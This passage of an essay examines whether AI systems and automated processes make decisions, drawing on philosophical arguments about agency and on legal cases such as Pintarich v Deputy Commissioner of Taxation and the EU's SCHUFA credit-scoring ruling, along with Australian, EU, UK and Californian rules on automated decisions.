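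If the argument works, such agents presumably also decide things, since deciding requires less than free will. The argument also rightly excludes the thermostat. We could say that the thermostat wants the room to be warm, but we don't need to, because its temperature sensor and switch explain everything it does.

An obvious objection is that someone with the program, the random numbers and enough time could calculate Voyager's every move without mentioning its goals. Martela can reply that a complete description of a diner's neurons might let us calculate her order too, and we would still explain it by saying that she wanted something filling. That reply seems right, because if Voyager needs iron, finds one cave blocked and heads for another, an explanation that leaves out the iron misses that both routes were ways to get it.

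But an explanation by goals and intentions works equally well whether the agent formed its intentions or merely acquired them. So even if we accept everything Martela says, his argument that language models decide succeeds only if deciding is not a separate mental act. If it is, he would also need to show that the models form their intentions. His argument also depends on there being no better explanation, which could change as researchers learn more about how these systems work.

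### The case against artificial agency

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They argue that a bacterium has it because it keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive, while an AI system only optimises objectives that its designers have set. An AI system seems to have goals if we look at it in Dennett's way, but they consider this "more apparent than real". They add that language models can't learn from experience as it happens and have no body with which to engage with the world.

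The point about objectives is weaker than it seems, because the bacterium didn't choose to aim at survival either. Evolution gave it that aim. Formosa and his colleagues could reply that survival is still the bacterium's own concern, since it will die if it fails, whereas nothing much happens to a language model that gives a bad answer. This is a real difference, but it isn't obvious that deciding depends on it. People decide many things that don't affect their survival, such as what to have for dinner.

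A language model's settings normally stay fixed while people use it, which is why the definition in "Discovering Agents" generally doesn't count a trained policy as an agent. But agents like Voyager keep records and change their tactics in response to what happens. Deciding also doesn't require lasting memory, since a man with severe amnesia may be unable to form new memories that last and can still decide between tea and coffee.

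Formosa and colleagues also argue that AI systems lack full autonomy, because they can't critically examine the values that training has given them. An autonomous agent also needs a decent range of options. They use the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. The man isn't living an autonomous life, but he can surely decide to drink the water now, so a system could lack autonomy and still make decisions.

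In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong sets out a different objection: agents act for reasons, having reasons requires understanding, and artificial systems understand nothing. Wong points out that defenders of artificial agency can answer that some primitive actions don't require reasons or a mind. This reply may show that artificial systems can act, but it doesn't help much with deciding, since a spider that crosses a wall may be acting without having decided to cross it. To show that a model decides, defenders would have to argue that it does understand something, or that weighing considerations doesn't require understanding.

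Wong also separates the question of whether a system is an agent from the question of which parts of its behaviour are its own actions. Even if Qwen3-4B is an agent that normally decides whether to call a tool, we can still ask the second question about whether it decided to set the volume to 100 when the researchers steered it towards a call.

Although the researchers steered the model, it could still have decided to set the volume, for the bad reasons it wrote down, rather than being only their instrument. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who want to send you for a walk at lunchtime. If they want you to walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to walk, and if they succeed, you have decided, even though they caused your decision. If the same is true of the model, the success of steering doesn't show that models never decide. The case against the model having decided would be stronger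 if steering bypassed its reasoning and forced out the words of the tool call, as a chip might move your legs while you were still wondering whether to go.

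## When the law says that a machine has decided

Judges must settle whether a decision occurred when someone's money depends on the answer. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a computer-generated letter was a decision to waive most of the interest on a man's tax debt. Two of the three judges held that it wasn't, because nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. In 2023, the European Union's highest court held that a credit score could be a decision, even though the firm that calculated it doesn't lend money.

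### A letter that nobody read

Joseph Pintarich filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014, the Australian Taxation Office told him he owed $1,156,787.72, including about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest, and the request went to an officer named Ian Celantano, who spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December.

The two men remembered the call differently. Pintarich recalled Celantano saying that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich was to pay the tax in full while the office considered waiving the interest.

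Celantano then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter and sent it out without his reading it. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this "payout figure" as including an estimate of the interest. Celantano couldn't later explain how the sentence about interest had got there. He said he had made no decision about the interest, because he thought he lacked the authority to waive so much. (He was wrong about that.)

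Pintarich's bank relied on the letter and lent him the money, and he paid the office on time, though account statements sent in the meantime still showed the larger debt. The office then told him that he still owed the interest. In May 2016 it waived part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived nearly all of it, and that the office couldn't exercise the same power again.

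### Why the majority found no decision

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, much like Pintarich, thought the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would clear the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward sign of that conclusion. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and no other official was considering it, so by this test the letter did not convey a decision to waive it.

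The majority in *Pintarich* took this test from a case about a refugee tribunal. A tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to the registry, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent further arguments. The court had to determine whether the decision was already final. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so the case was only about the outward act. The *Pintarich* majority acknowledged this difference but thought the test captured what making a decision generally involves, while accepting that it might not apply to every legal issue.

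Pintarich's lawyers relied on a case that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The local council granted one application, and a court held that by doing so the council had decided to refuse the other, even if it never considered the refusal separately. Some people similarly say that McGuire's chairman decided to increase emissions by approving the program that would increase them. The majority answered that the polo case was about whether a tribunal could review the refusal. They also noted that granting one application necessarily meant refusing the other, whereas agreeing to a payment date doesn't necessarily mean waiving interest.

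The majority's test requires a mind but not a separate act of deciding. Celantano would have met it if the reasons for waiving the interest had simply led him to conclude that he should. The template couldn't meet the test because it inserted the sentence about interest without weighing anything.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr agreed with the others about what the letter meant, but thought it was a decision. He asked whether Celantano was acting within the office's normal practices, and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. Celantano had the authority to waive the interest, was handling the request, and deliberately had the letter sent.

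Kerr compared this to dictating a letter that comes back with a mistake and signing it without reading it. He also pointed out that a court order is a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended, which is why courts have a procedure for correcting slips. But looking official isn't enough. People could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher. Kerr's approach is close to the public-commitment view, except that Bergstra would also require explicit intentions.

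The tax office accepted that the letter contained a decision about when Pintarich could pay, but denied that it contained one about the interest. Kerr found this split artificial. The majority's test does explain it, since Celantano had reached a conclusion about the payment date but not about the interest. But Pintarich and his bank could see only the letter, not what Celantano had or hadn't concluded.

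Kerr was also worried about automation. He wrote that complex decisions made "without any requirement of human mental processes" were rapidly becoming unexceptional, and that the legal idea of a decision had to change accordingly. If a decision requires a mental process and computer programs have none, a program that assesses thousands of applications makes no decisions unless a statute provides otherwise.

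However, the template is a poor example of a machine deciding. It didn't assess Pintarich's request, and Kerr's comparison would work just as well with a careless human typist. A system that read the accountant's letter, weighed the reasons and then waived the interest would be a much harder case. Under the majority's test, the answer would depend on whether the system has anything that counts as a mental process, which is as unsettled as whether language models have intentions.

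### Criticism of the ruling

The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, doubts that they will be. She cites a journalist's 2017 count of 29 legislative provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that let computers make decisions on behalf of officials. She also fears that people will lose trust in official letters if agencies can disown them. In October 2018, Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal, which Huggins calls a missed opportunity.

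The ruling could also hurt someone who wants to challenge a letter. Australia's main federal statute on judicial review lets people ask a court to review a "decision". If a program rejects someone's claim for a benefit and no official considers the claim, the agency might argue that there is nothing to review. *Deliberation and automation* (2019) calls for a flexible, modern interpretation of the existing principles, or new principles, to address this problem. The majority accepted that their test might not apply to every issue, which leaves some room for such a change.

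The majority's caution has some merit, because if every misprint bound the government, one faulty template could cancel thousands of debts. But courts have other ways of dealing with misprints. Kerr noted that an agency can sometimes disown a decision that rested on a serious legal error. The tax office chose not to argue this and maintained instead that it had never made a decision. If the letter had been treated as a flawed decision, the office would at least have had to show what the legal flaw was.

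Pintarich might also have had a better case if he had argued from the start that he and the office had made a contract, or that the office couldn't go back on a statement he had relied on. He raised these arguments only on appeal, and all three judges refused to consider them so late. So people who rely on a mistaken official letter won't necessarily lose, but after *Pintarich* they may not be able to treat the letter itself as a decision.

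### A credit score as a decision

The European case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan.

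OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores. It refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". These are decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. A German court asked whether calculating OQ's score was already such a decision, and the Court of Justice held that it was if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The reasoning has three steps:

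1. The regulation doesn't define "decision", but its wording covers acts that significantly affect a person without having legal effects. Its preamble adds that a decision "may include a measure". The concept is therefore broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score entirely by automated processing.
3. The German court had found that when a score was too low, banks refused the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore significantly affected the person applying.

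The judges supported this reading by arguing that there would be a "lacuna in legal protection" if only the bank's refusal were a decision and the score were mere preparation. OQ couldn't then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She could ask the bank, but banks generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores. The restrictions on automated decisions wouldn't cover the scoring either, even though it largely determines who gets a loan.

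As a result, an agency may calculate such scores only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person must also have safeguards, such as the right to have a human intervene and to contest the outcome. The court left it to the German judges to determine whether German law authorised what SCHUFA did.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a second case, in which an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the procedure used their data to reach its result.

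### The same score, sent to two banks

Suppose SCHUFA calculates a score of 85.96% for an applicant and sends it to two banks. The first refuses everyone who scores below 90%. The second checks the payslips of applicants with low scores. On the court's reasoning, the score is a decision when the first bank uses it but perhaps not when the second does, although SCHUFA did the same thing for both.

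In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot points out that an agency has to tell people about an automated decision before processing their data, when it may not yet know how a customer will use the score. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had proposed a slightly narrower test. The customer would have to draw strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice", as Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports. That would exclude one-off uses, but SCHUFA would still need to know each customer's practice.

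Genicot suggests that all credit scores might count as decisions. He points to American law, under which credit agencies must disclose scores to consumers no matter how anyone later uses them. But lawmakers can require this disclosure without calling a score a decision, as the American rule does.

If the first bank lowered its cut-off to 85%, the applicant would get her loan even though her score hadn't changed. On the selection view, the bank's rule therefore selects between lending and refusing, and the score is only an input. The Court of Justice looked instead at what largely determines the outcome for the applicant. This would be too broad as a general account of deciding, because a doctor's diagnosis may determine whether an insurer pays, but few people would say that the doctor decided to reject the claim.

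### Who has to answer

The Australian test allowed the tax office to disown part of its letter, which left Pintarich with a debt he thought he had cleared. The European test imposes duties on SCHUFA, even though it never chose to refuse OQ a loan. The bank isn't excused, since the court left open the possibility that its refusal was also a decision. Making both answerable seems sensible, because SCHUFA knows how it calculated the score and the bank knows how much it relied on that score.

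The rulings are compatible because the courts were answering different questions. The Australian judges had to determine whether an official had exercised a power that a statute gave him. In Pintarich's circumstances, that statute allowed the Commissioner to waive interest only if "satisfied" of certain things, such as that special circumstances made it fair. It makes sense to look for a mental process when the law requires someone to be satisfied. The European judges had to determine whether a person was entitled to protection from the effects of a calculation, and those effects are the same whether or not anyone thought about her.

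Applying each test to the other case shows how much they differ. If the bank's software had refused OQ automatically, nobody would have decided to refuse her under the Australian test, even though she would still have been denied a loan. Under the European judges' broad reading of "decision", Pintarich's letter would probably count as one, because it significantly affected him by leading him to borrow over $800,000.

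### Statutes that treat a computer's output as an official's decision

Lawmakers can avoid the problem in *Pintarich* with a deeming provision, which requires courts to treat one thing as another. Kerr cited an early example in Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011. Under Australia's social security law, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and those decisions count as the department head's own.

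The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal laws, now has standard advice on this. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which is not law, advises departments that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. A law that gives this authority must also name, by position or title, the person with ultimate responsibility. It typically provides that the system's decision is "taken to be made by the nominated person", usually a minister or the head of an agency.

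A provision that treats a machine's decision as the minister's gives the affected person a decision to rely on or challenge, and an official who must answer for it. It doesn't imply that the minister thought about the case. Daly observes in *Accountable Automated Decision-making* that authorising automation by statute weakens the argument that a machine's decision is not a decision at all.

Such a provision might not have helped Pintarich, though. It establishes whose decision it is when a program makes one, but a court must still determine whether the program made one. The template never assessed his request, so the tax office could have argued that there was no decision to attribute to anyone. A clearer law would give any letter sent by an authorised system the effect it appears to have until the agency formally corrects it.

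Deeming provisions become more controversial when the law requires judgement. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026) describes a Bill, introduced in May 2026, that would permit automated decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. According to Feedbagel's *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, the Bill expressly covers cases that involve discretion, evaluative judgement or "a state of mind being formed". The Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises amendments moved in the Senate on 18 August, none of which concerns automation.

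The wording about a state of mind seems designed for laws that require an official to be "satisfied" of something. A program could then take the official's place without anyone having to show that the program was satisfied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) objects to automating the weighing of factors when there is no right answer, but not to automating calculations that have one. OPC's guidance raises a related concern, that a system may apply fixed criteria inflexibly when the law calls for judging each case on its merits.

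Australia still has no general law on the subject. In September 2026, the government was consulting on a framework, and the independent MP Kate Chaney had introduced her own Bill. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the Bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. Both efforts follow the Robodebt scandal, in which an unlawful automated scheme wrongly told hundreds of thousands of Australians that they owed the government money.

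### What counts as automated

Most current rules define when a decision is automated, and leave "decision" itself undefined:

| Rules | When a decision is automated |
|---|---|
| Australia, OPC's drafting guidance | A computer system does part or all of the work of reaching an administrative decision |
| Australia, privacy law from December 2026 | A program makes the decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making it |
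| EU, Article 22 of the GDPR | The decision is based solely on automated processing |
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No human is meaningfully involved in taking the decision |
| California, privacy regulations | Technology replaces human decision-making, or a business uses its output to decide without human involvement |

OPC's definition is the broadest because it covers an official who reads a computer's summary of a case and then makes up her own mind. The UK and Californian rules would normally exclude her decision. The Australian privacy rule requires organisations to disclose such uses of personal information in their privacy policies. It could cover a credit score, much as the SCHUFA ruling does, because calculating the score may be directly related to the lender's decision.

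The UK and Californian rules test for human thought, as the majority in *Pintarich* did, but when it is absent they treat the result as an automated decision rather than as no decision at all. If the decision is significant enough, the affected person gains extra rights. These rules are better suited to protecting people from automation, since a firm can't escape its duties by showing that nobody was thinking.

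Firms can try to escape rules on automated decisions by adding a person who does very little. California's regulations therefore specify what human involvement requires. The person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the outcome. A loan officer who clicks "refuse" whenever a score is below 90% doesn't meet this standard. It is harder to classify an officer who opens every file, is free to overrule the score and has never done so. She may have agreed with the score each time, or she may have stopped reading the files months ago, and the bank's records could look the same either way.
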